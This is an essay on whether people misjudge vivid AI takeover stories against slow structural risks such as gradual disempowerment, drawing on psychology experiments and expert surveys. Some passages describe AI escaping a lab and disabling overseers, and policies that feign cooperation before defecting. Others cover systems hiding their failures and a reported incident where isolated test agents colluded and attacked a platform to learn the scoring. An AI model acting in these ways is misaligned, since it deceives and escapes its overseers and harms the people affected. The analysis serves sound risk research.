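# Biases in comparing vivid AI takeover scenarios with diffuse structural AI risk

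## Takeover stories, structural risk, and what would count as a bias

Researchers who study catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) mostly describe it in one of two ways. In a takeover scenario, one or more AI systems seize decisive power from humans through identifiable acts. For example, they might copy themselves out of a laboratory and disable the people who could switch them off. Structural risk arises from how AI changes incentives, competition and institutions, with no single misuse or malfunction to blame. For example, companies might automate because their rivals do, governments might follow, and after some decades people might have lost their say over their own future without any attack.

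People who fund research or write laws have to weigh these dangers against each other, and they must rely on judgement because neither catastrophe has ever happened. Some writers think people underrate structural risk because it makes a poor story, while others suspect the opposite. To work out who is right, we first need to know exactly what people are comparing and what would show that they had compared it badly.

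### Structural risk

The term "structural risk" comes from two political scientists, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Most discussions at the time sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to look further back, and used the railways of 1914 as an example. On one prominent reading, Europe's interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped to bring on a general war. Historians still dispute this reading, but if it is right, the trains contributed to a catastrophe while running as their designers intended.

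Structural risks differ from misuse and accidents in how much they depend on any one agent's behaviour. Stopping a malicious user or making an engineer more careful makes misuse or an accident much less likely, but in a structural case, changing one agent's behaviour leaves the level of risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

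The same event can fall under more than one heading. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car had a fatal crash, which commentators at first blamed on its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was an accident with a structural cause, but the engineers still chose to switch off the brake, and the label "structural" can obscure that. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that the word suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

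Jess Whittlestone and a co-author argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that if structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. They allow that one could instead count only the risks in which structural causes matter most, though the boundary of that category would be vague. Comparing structural risk with takeover scenarios requires this narrower category, and its vagueness gives force to the complaint that structural risk is too broad to be wrong.

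### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

A second distinction concerns the path to disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe. Her standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that takes control of the world's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions begin in many AI systems instead of one, and they spread within particular sectors before failures in one sector start to harm others.

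Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated video has made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow the blackouts, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars that weakened governments cannot contain. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to think that nobody would ever recover from it.

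### Gradual disempowerment

Kasirzadeh's slow path still ends in a crash, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one that need not. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because of votes and consumer choice, but also in large part because these systems need people. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs human minds to carry it. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and a ruler with human security forces has to worry that they will refuse an order. Rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income, give a partial preview of what happens when a state needs its people less.

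AI that does the work better and more cheaply would weaken human influence everywhere at once. No AI system has to plot against anyone for this to happen, because managers and officials who keep humans involved lose ground to those who do not. Institutions also cannot easily correct one another, because companies that grow rich on automation can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version written for a machine-learning conference, argues that the loss of influence would be permanent and could end in extinction, since human flourishing uses up resources on a global scale.

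How plausible this is depends on how much institutions treat people well because they need them, rather than because of laws, habits and moral commitments that might outlast the need. Many states look after pensioners even though pensioners do little paid work. But pensioners also vote and have working children.

### The whimper and the bang

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano covered both kinds of story in his blog post *What failure looks like* (2019). He describes the stereotype of AI catastrophe as a powerful, malicious system that takes its creators by surprise and quickly overpowers everyone else. He thinks failure will probably not look like that, though he grants that very fast AI progress would make it look more like the stereotype.

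Part I of the post describes the "whimper". Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure over short periods, and these differ from what people want. For example, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. Automated police therefore drive complaints down, partly by hiding their own failures, and automated companies deliver profits by manipulating customers. For a while, people notice these problems and fix the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for human reasoning to correct. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and many people really will be getting richer.

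In Part II, the "bang", training searches through an enormous number of possible policies, and a policy that seeks influence for its own sake will score well because doing the job well is a good way to gain influence. Such systems behave well at first, then stop cooperating during some period of weakness, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, when humans could not recover from many automated systems failing together.

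Part II is a takeover scenario, though it has no single mastermind. Part I is closer to structural risk, and Whittlestone and her co-author list it as a structural case because competent people with no bad intentions hand over control to stay competitive. It still differs from gradual disempowerment because the AI systems in Part I pursue the wrong targets, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if every system did what its owner asked.

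### Vivid, sudden, and with a culprit

Takeover stories tend to be vivid and sudden and to have an agent at the centre, while structural stories tend to be diffuse and slow and to have none. These are three separate differences, and a structural story can be vivid and sudden without having a power-seeking AI at its centre. For example, nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after a first strike. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI might undermine that ability by helping states to find hidden submarines and missiles, so that in a crisis even a government with purely defensive motives would feel pressure to escalate first. The resulting war would be easy to picture and could be over in a day, but no AI system would have sought power, and none would need to take part in the fighting.

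| Story | Speed | AI agent seeking power? | As usually told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence overpowers humanity | Sudden | Yes, one | Vivid |
| AI destabilises nuclear deterrence | Sudden | No | Vivid |
| Kasirzadeh's 2040 collapse | Slow, then sudden | No | Vivid |
| One system quietly buys up control over twenty years | Slow | Yes, one | Could be either |
| Gradual disempowerment | Slow | None needed | Diffuse |

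Unlike speed and agency, which are features of the events in a scenario, vividness depends on how the scenario is described. The reception of Christiano's post illustrates the difference. In the comments, Carl Shulman complained that the post's phrasing misled readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control of the world. He quoted a Vox article whose writer had taken Part I to be about human irrelevance and not quite about extinction. Christiano agreed that robot armies are an important part of Part II. He also conceded that Part I is misleading about time, since the slow phase could look brief to an onlooker, with a robot takeover following perhaps a year or so later. Readers who found Part I mild and drawn-out were therefore responding partly to how it was written.

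If people rate a takeover story as more likely than a structural one, the cause might be the detail in the text, the speed of the events or the presence of a villain. Experimenters could identify the cause only by varying one of these at a time.

### What would count as a bias

A bias is a systematic error of judgement, unlike scattered mistakes that cancel out. Suppose a foundation director gives gradual disempowerment a 10% chance and takeover 5%. She may still worry more about takeover, and she may spend her whole budget on preventing it. Probability, concern and attention are separate, and a bias can affect any one of them without affecting the others.

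Her spending may not even be a mistake. Suppose ten million dollars would cut the chance of takeover from 5% to 4.9%, but the chance of gradual disempowerment only from 10% to 9.99%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, spending the money on takeover prevents ten times as much expected harm. The benefit is the severity of the outcome multiplied by the reduction in its probability, whatever that probability was to begin with. So a small budget for structural risk does not prove that anyone thinks the risk is small.

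One commenter on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit's follow-up post about how people respond to his argument, called the concerns important and admitted to having no refutation of them. The commenter still planned to continue with technical alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, because the next steps there were clear. But the same person also reported an impulse to dismiss those concerns to justify the choice. Low attention to a risk may therefore start as a sensible division of labour and then lower the estimate of the risk.

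*Introduction to the special issue* (Dunwoody, 2009) describes two tests for the probabilities themselves, following the psychologist Kenneth Hammond. The first is coherence, which is whether judgements obey logic or a formal model. For probabilities, that means the rules of probability theory. The second is accuracy, which Hammond calls correspondence, and it is whether judgements match what happens in the world.

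A coherence test needs only a person's estimates. If someone gives takeover a 6% chance this century, gradual disempowerment 4%, and "one or the other" 12%, her estimates are inconsistent, because the chance that at least one of two things happens cannot exceed the sum of their chances, here 10%. An answer of 8% would be coherent only if she gives a 2% chance to futures that count as both. When definitions overlap, as they do with structural risk, a tester has to settle which futures count as both before calling anyone incoherent. The test also does not show which estimate is wrong, since she could fix the inconsistency by lowering the 12% or by raising one of the other two.

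Testing forecasts for accuracy would show the direction of a bias, but it requires outcomes. A weather forecaster who says "10% chance of rain" on a thousand days gets a thousand results to check. Nobody has a record like that for the end of human control, and a few years without a takeover are weak evidence. If one forecaster puts takeover at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, ten years without a takeover had a probability of about 90% on the first view and 99% on the second. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another, is about 1.09, so those ten years do little to settle a tenfold disagreement. Forecasts of gradual disempowerment are even harder to check, because there may be no date on which to score them. For events that have never occurred, coherence is the only one of the two tests that can be applied directly today.

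There is little evidence that people with coherent beliefs are also more accurate. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, asked economists about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, and found no link between inconsistent beliefs and inaccurate ones. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, see little evidence that incoherence does people much harm. The philosopher David Thorstad adds, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, that accuracy and coherence can conflict, so a sensible thinker may risk some inconsistency to get closer to the truth. An incoherent set of estimates contains at least one wrong number, but the person who holds it may still predict the future as well as someone whose estimates are coherent.

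### Two rival claims

Several writers argue that people underweight structural risk. Kasirzadeh argues that the conventional discussion overlooks the accumulative path. Kulveit goes further and describes how intelligent people avoid the argument in conversation. Some "flinch", meaning their attention shifts to more familiar dangers. Others play what he calls a shell game. They say that the state will redistribute the wealth, culture will restrain the state, and the economy will somehow support the culture, so the burden always rests on whichever institution is not under discussion. Kulveit presents these as his own impressions and says he does not know what is really going on. He also has a stake in the matter because the theory is his own, and someone who answers that the state will redistribute the wealth may have thought about the argument and disagreed.

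The opposing claim is that people overweight structural risk, because a slow danger leaves time to respond and forecasters who extend a trend tend to leave the response out. Shulman made a version of this argument against the slow phase that Christiano describes. He expects the intermediate states to be unstable, because people who still have fairly well-aligned AI will use it to reverse the damage, and people who have lost that power will soon lose nearly everything. If he is right, futures with a long period of partial human control deserve less probability than their prominence in the literature suggests.

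An arithmetic error could also inflate the estimate of structural risk. Kulveit accepts that gradual disempowerment matters most in worlds where no rapid loss of control comes first. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on his paper, also notes that other failures could arrive earlier and faster. Suppose the chance of an early takeover is 30%, and the chance of gradual disempowerment if none occurs is 20%. The overall chance of gradual disempowerment without an early takeover is then 20% of the remaining 70%, or 14%. Someone who compares the 20% directly with the 30% is treating a conditional probability as an unconditional one, and overstates the structural risk by more than two fifths even if all their beliefs about institutions are correct.

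The two claims can both be true, because Kulveit's evidence is mostly about attention and Shulman's objection is about probability. People could easily think too little about structural risk and still overestimate its probability when asked for a number.

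## Whether risks that are easier to recall or picture seem more likely

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. This could make a vivid takeover story seem more probable than a diffuse structural one. But some of the classic experiments are weaker evidence than they appear, and structural harms are in the news every day, which could make them easier to recall than takeover scenarios.

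### Recalling cases and imagining new ones

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named the availability heuristic in *Availability*. A woman estimating how common divorce is in her town, for example, might start to think of divorced acquaintances and conclude that divorce is common if names come quickly. She does not have to finish the list, because people can sense how easy a search will be before they carry it out. In one study, participants had seven seconds to guess how many flowers, Russian novelists or members of some other category they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average guess correlated at 0.93 with the average number that people actually produced.

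Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because common things are easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes examples easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman played recordings of 39 names, with either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or the reverse. Listeners who tried to recall the names remembered on average 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list held more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

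In their best-known study, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their opening letter. The result held when Tversky and Kahneman changed the design and when they paid people for accuracy. However, only eight consonants are more common in third place, and all five in the study came from those eight. Someone could therefore have answered wrongly without relying on ease of recall, by believing that consonants are more common in first place, which is true of most of them.

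People can't recall events that have never happened, so they have to imagine them. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with two grids of crosses, one with three rows of eight and the other with nine rows of two. A path runs from top to bottom through one cross in each row, so both grids have 512 paths (8³ and 2⁹). But the short paths across the wide grid are easier to picture, and 46 of 54 people thought that grid had more. The median guesses were 40 paths for the wide grid and 18 for the other.

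Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people may judge the likelihood of a unique event, such as a war, by trying to build a story that leads to it from the present. If no reasonable story comes to mind, the event would seem nearly impossible, and if one compelling story does, it would seem probable. They also expected these stories to be simple, with one obvious thing changing and most others held constant, because people find it hard to follow several factors that affect each other. This part of their article is speculative, but it is the most relevant to AI. A takeover story can change only the AI and leave society as it is, whereas gradual disempowerment requires companies, governments and culture to change together, each making the others worse.

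### Deaths, diseases and elections

Researchers soon extended the idea from letters and names to real dangers. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge how often people die from each of 41 causes. In one version, participants first learned the yearly toll of a single cause as a reference point. Participants overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They also exaggerated some causes and played down others that were equally frequent. For example, they judged homicide to be about as common as fatal stroke, although stroke killed roughly eleven times as many Americans. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested several possible sources of these errors, including how often people hear about a cause, how memorable it is and how easy it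 is to imagine. Participants could not correct for these influences even when the experimenters told them to.

Many later writers concluded that people overestimate dramatic deaths because the media over-report them. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, found that media coverage does favour dramatic deaths, but that people's judgements are not biased in the same way. This matters for AI because the dramatic-deaths result is the closest the classic literature comes to comparing a vivid danger with a dull one. The other bias, the overestimation of rare causes, does not depend on how dramatic they are, so it would inflate estimates of both takeover and gradual disempowerment if both are improbable.

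The evidence that imagination changes expectations is more direct. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, gave 120 students a description of an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Half of each group only read the description, and the other half also imagined having the disease. Compared with students who only read the description, those who imagined the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

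The second result matters more for structural risk. In the study of famous names, listeners remembered more of the famous names and remembered them more easily, so the number of examples could explain the error. In the disease study, everyone had one disease to think about, and the difficulty of picturing it made it seem less likely. If the same thing happens with AI, a lecturer who asks an audience to imagine gradual disempowerment without giving them anything concrete to picture could leave them less worried than before.

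Other experiments also found that imagining an event can make it seem more likely, though the effect varies. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and each group became more inclined to expect the result it had imagined. Later postal experiments with several hundred people had more success in changing expectations about diet than about heart disease. All these experiments concern familiar events in the near future. A student who has had a headache can draw on that experience, but nobody has comparable experience to draw on when imagining the end of human control.

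### From ease to a bias against structural risk

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. A takeover is easier to picture than a slow loss of influence.
2. Whatever is easier to picture seems more probable.
3. So people give structural risk too little probability in comparison with takeover.

The conclusion depends on two further assumptions. The first is that easily recalled examples, such as news stories about deepfakes and lay-offs, do not also make structural risk seem more likely. The second is that the vividness of takeover does not make it seem less likely, as it might to someone who associates takeover with films.

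Showing that availability changed an estimate also doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. In the study of letters, anyone could count the words and see that people were wrong, but no such count exists for AI catastrophes. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of takeover, and an unimaginative forecaster says 3%. If a film raises her estimate to 6% by making takeover easier to picture, availability has made her more accurate. Tversky and Kahneman hoped that knowing which heuristic someone used would reveal whether the judgement was likely to be too high or too low. It can reveal the direction in which the heuristic shifts an estimate, but whether the final estimate is too high also depends on the person's initial estimate and what else influenced them.

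### Which kind of risk comes to mind more easily

Academic writing offers some evidence that takeover is easier to picture. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that authors often describe AI as a human-like rival and seldom discuss infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They want attention to shift from the worst imaginable outcome to the conditions under which people build and use AI. However, they searched for papers in September 2024, before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, and used terms such as "human extinction", "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI", which favour papers about takeover. Their review describes how academics write about machines that escape control and does not measure how easily readers imagine other dangers.

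Outside that literature, structural harms may be easier to recall. A newspaper reader in 2023 could have named a fabricated video, a biased hiring program or a company that planned to replace staff with software, but not an AI system that had seized power. Structural harms would therefore have seemed more likely if people judge by past cases, but takeover probably would have if they judge by how easily they can build a story about the future. The availability heuristic alone does not establish which way people judge.

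Recalling structural harms is also different from imagining structural catastrophe. Someone who can list ten deepfakes may still be unable to picture a world in which elections continue but no longer affect anything. Those examples might make that outcome seem more likely, because they look like early stages of it, or they might make structural risk seem like a collection of ordinary problems that societies already handle.

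Science fiction has a similarly uncertain effect. Films supply images of takeover, and Tversky and Kahneman thought many readers must have noticed that an accidental nuclear war seems more likely after they have watched one in a film. They based this on common experience, not an experiment. But viewers also know that films are invented, and some AI experts treat the resemblance as a reason to dismiss the risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another named the idea that the danger comes from rogue AI rather than from structural harms that slowly accumulate. Both could picture takeover but still rejected it. Field selected these answers from optional comments, so they show that some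 experts discount takeover because it resembles science fiction, but not how common this is.

### What AI researchers worried about in 2023

A large survey of AI researchers allows a rough test of these ideas. For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the research group AI Impacts emailed people who had published at six leading machine-learning venues in the previous year and offered them $50 to take part. It received responses from 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working addresses. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full analysis, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2025, two years after the fieldwork.

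A random subset of 1,345 researchers rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, from none to extreme. The table lists the scenarios in order of how many people chose "extreme". The two right-hand columns, which are not from Grace and colleagues, roughly classify each scenario by whether news readers would have seen examples by October 2023 and whether it suggests a sudden disaster.

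| Rank | Scenario | Examples in the news? | Sudden disaster? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information | Yes | No |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion | Yes | No |
| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | Yes | No |
| 4 | AI worsens economic inequality | Yes | No |
| 5 | Dangerous groups use AI to make tools such as engineered viruses | Few | Yes |
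| 6 | Biased AI makes injustice worse | Yes | No |
| 7 | A powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | No | Yes |
| 8 | People spend less time with each other and more with AI | Some | No |
| 9 | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | No | No |
| 10 | Powerful AI with the wrong goals reduces the role of humans in decisions | No | No |
| 11 | Near-full automation makes people struggle to find meaning | No | No |

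False information ranked first, with 86% of researchers calling it a substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%, and economic inequality was at 71%. These three harms are structural in a broad sense, and all ranked above the scenario closest to a takeover, a misaligned AI using powerful weapons, which came seventh. If vividness were the main influence on concern, that scenario should have ranked higher. Familiarity better explains the top of the list.

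But the scenarios closest to gradual disempowerment ranked near the bottom. Only 47% of researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern about people becoming economically powerless, and the loss of human decision-making ranked even lower on extreme concern. Among the five scenarios with few or no examples in the news, the two sudden disasters ranked fifth and seventh overall, and the three slow ones ranked last. This pattern is consistent with familiarity affecting concern most, and vividness increasing concern when a danger is unfamiliar. Five scenarios are too few to establish this, however, and the sudden disasters may have ranked higher because they are the most likely to kill people.

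The two automation scenarios may also have ranked low because researchers expected full automation to come after the thirty years covered by the question about concern. Researchers who answered a different part of the survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people by 2116. Someone with that forecast could reasonably worry little about mass economic powerlessness before 2053. But the forecast depended heavily on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about every *task* instead of every occupation, the 50% date was 2047, which falls within the thirty years.

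Wording also mattered in surveys of job loss. Grace and colleagues compare their 47% with public polls in which 50% and 68% of respondents were concerned about AI causing unemployment, and with a Gallup poll in which 75% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. They suggest that people agree less readily when a question describes a more extreme outcome. The public readily believed that AI would cause job loss in general, but fewer people accepted that it would leave the population without economic power, which gradual disempowerment depends on.

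These figures measure how concerning researchers found each scenario, not how likely they thought it was. A researcher could have called a scenario concerning because it seemed likely, because it would be terrible, or both, and Grace and colleagues say that their data cannot separate these reasons. The survey's three questions about human extinction also do not show which scenarios researchers thought more likely, because they combine extinction with any "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", fast or slow.

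Two other questions bear more directly on how researchers viewed takeover. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power, which is central to the most vivid stories, was the only trait whose median rating fell below an even chance. They also asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". These answers are hard to reconcile with the view that vividness had greatly inflated researchers' estimates of takeover.

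### Giving people a vivid story

Experimenters can avoid some of these difficulties by assigning texts at random. Field did this with 111 AI experts, mostly academics, who each read one of four pieces. The first was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose because it presents a vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future. The second was an excerpt in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains the worry about AI systems with the wrong goals. The third was Bill Joy's essay warning about technology more broadly, and the fourth was a news article about AI that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

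Readers' opinions moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant difference between the readings. Even the emotional scenario and the ordinary news article had similar effects. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One participant complained that the piece they read had "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field's result does not support the idea that a vivid story easily changes expert opinion, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With two groups of that size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect for a short text. The readings also differed in author, argument and subject, not only in vividness, and Field did not ask about structural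 risk separately.

Two much larger experiments on other subjects tested the effects of vivid stories. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that helps people write a story about their own lives under some future event. It uses facts about the writer to create an opening, then suggests short continuations that the writer can accept or ignore. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the story was about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life. Some participants instead read an expert's story about the same issue, and others used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

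Writing about themselves made people feel much closer to the risk, but it affected their policy views less reliably. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How close the risk feels | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
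| Policy attitudes | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Science funding is the more diffuse of the two subjects, because cuts do their damage slowly, through institutions, and without an attacker. People could still make the cuts feel close, which suggests that the vagueness of structural risk is partly a failure of storytelling. Someone could write an equally personal story about gradual disempowerment, perhaps about a voter whose representative no longer needs her taxes or her work. About a third of the favourable comments in the satellite experiment came from people who had discovered how much they relied on satellites, for card payments among other things. People may also rely on human influence over institutions without noticing until it fails.

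Ashkinaze and colleagues think that attitudes to science funding moved less than those to satellite security because people had already made up their minds about it. Science funding had received about thirty times as much news coverage in the preceding two years, and participants who knew less about science funding changed their attitudes more. If that explanation is right, a vivid AI story should have less effect as public debate continues and more people form settled opinions about AI. But the experimenters did not vary how settled people's opinions were, so other differences between the two studies could explain the result.

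Details also gave participants reasons to doubt the story. The 14-month wait was among the most common reasons people gave both for the story's success and for its failure. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy behind it, which would be a serious drawback in a story about institutions. Nobody in either experiment estimated a probability, and the researchers measured attitudes immediately after the writing. The results show that a vivid story can change how a risk feels and sometimes what people want governments to do about it, but they don't establish whether people also come to think the event more likely.

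### Rogue agents as remembered events

Since the summer of 2026, people have been able to recall a real case of AI agents acting together against their developers' wishes, which they previously had to imagine. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity exercise broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the following month and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

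That changes the availability argument, because takeover had been the risk without precedents. But the attack was far from a seizure of power, and according to METR, the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the exercise was scored. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when only one past case comes to mind, people judge by how closely the new situation resembles it. People may therefore see a closer resemblance to takeover if they remember a large group of agents coordinating in secret than if they remember the agents' trivial motive.

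A remembered event can also limit how much harm people expect. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study of flood plains by the geographer Robert Kates, who observed that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that concerned property managers. Similarly, the Hugging Face attack could make rogue behaviour seem both more likely and survivable. Polls that measure only how worried people are would mix these two effects.

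Another reason to read any polls from before and after July 2026 carefully is that the attack is evidence as well as a vivid memory. Suppose someone gave takeover a 5% chance and thought such an attack twice as likely in a world heading for takeover as in one that was not. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise to about 9.5% after the attack. A poll that found a rise of that size would not show bias.

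*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people who answered the same questions before and after an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believes that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, gave a talk and then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin. Respondents' average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 percentage points among those who had heard only a little about the subject, while none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates. Newcomers may have responded to a vivid picture or to arguments they had not met before, and the survey results don't show which. The audience had also chosen to attend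 a talk about AI killing everyone, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

Repeated surveys could help separate the effect of memory from the effect of evidence. The Hugging Face attack will be as informative in two years as it was in August 2026, unless researchers learn something new about it, but people will recall it less easily. If estimates of takeover risk jumped after the attack and then fall back without new evidence, availability is a likely cause of the jump. If they stay high, people probably changed their minds for a reason they still accept. Pollsters would have to ask the same people about gradual disempowerment in the same surveys, because a general rise in anxiety about AI would raise both estimates and leave the comparison between them unchanged.

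## Whether risks without a culprit or a date get less attention

People can think a danger is likely and still give it little time or money. Some researchers who study global catastrophes believe this regularly happens to dangers that build up slowly and have nobody in particular to blame, a description that fits structural risk.

### Sexy and unsexy catastrophes

In *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, Kuhlemann (2018) divided global catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones and thought that researchers concentrated too much on the sexy ones. The table follows a summary by Nathaniel Cooke, who wrote an introduction to risk research for forecasters.

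| | Sexy risks | Unsexy risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who studies them | Established disciplines | No single discipline or institution |
| Onset | Hours to a few years | Gradual build-up |
| Main driver | Advanced technology, which may also be the cure | Human behaviour and attitudes |
| Examples | Asteroid strikes, pandemics, hostile AI takeover | Climate change, overpopulation |

Her title names three mechanisms. Complexity makes an unsexy risk hard to study, explain and fund. Creeping normalcy means that people adjust to damage as it accumulates, often without noticing, until they regard a worse state of affairs as normal. Conceit concerns technology. People find it flattering to think that human ingenuity could produce a machine that destroys the world or an invention that saves it, whereas an unsexy risk may require them to change how they live. In a recorded talk, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic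 risks*, Kuhlemann (2019) added that people relabel unsexy risks as other kinds of problem. For example, politicians might treat gradual disempowerment as a matter for the employment ministry.

Gradual disempowerment has several features that might make a risk easy to neglect, since it crosses disciplines, builds up slowly, and depends on the choices of managers and officials. But it also requires machines that can do almost everyone's job, which makes technology look as powerful as a takeover does. If conceit about technology attracts attention to a risk, gradual disempowerment should get some of that attention. Creeping normalcy is the mechanism that fits best, because if a government automates one office a year, citizens may never see a change large enough to protest about.

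Kuhlemann's examples weaken the general claim. She classes climate change as an unsexy risk, yet for decades governments and newspapers have given it far more attention than hostile AI, so a slow danger without a villain can become a major public concern. Overpopulation, her main case, gets little attention from researchers on global catastrophe. She attributes this partly to cognitive bias, but birth rates have fallen in most of the world since the 1960s, and those researchers may have considered the danger and decided that it was shrinking. Neglect of a danger is evidence of bias only if there are separate reasons to think the danger is serious.

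### Boring apocalypses

Focusing on a single dramatic cause can also hide the conditions that make it deadly. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024, a reprint of their 2018 paper) uses a formula from disaster research in which risk is hazard multiplied by vulnerability and exposure. If the hazard is an earthquake, weak buildings make a town vulnerable, and being in an earthquake zone makes it exposed. Cooke warns against putting numbers into such formulas, but the multiplication is useful because it implies that halving the vulnerability reduces the risk as much as halving the hazard.

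Liu and colleagues think that researchers on existential risk mostly study hazards, especially events that could kill everyone directly. They don't consider this work mistaken, but they worry that success against one dramatic hazard will create a false sense of security, because slower and more complex processes can have the same outcome. A simple technical fix could even do harm if politicians adopt it instead of more difficult reforms.

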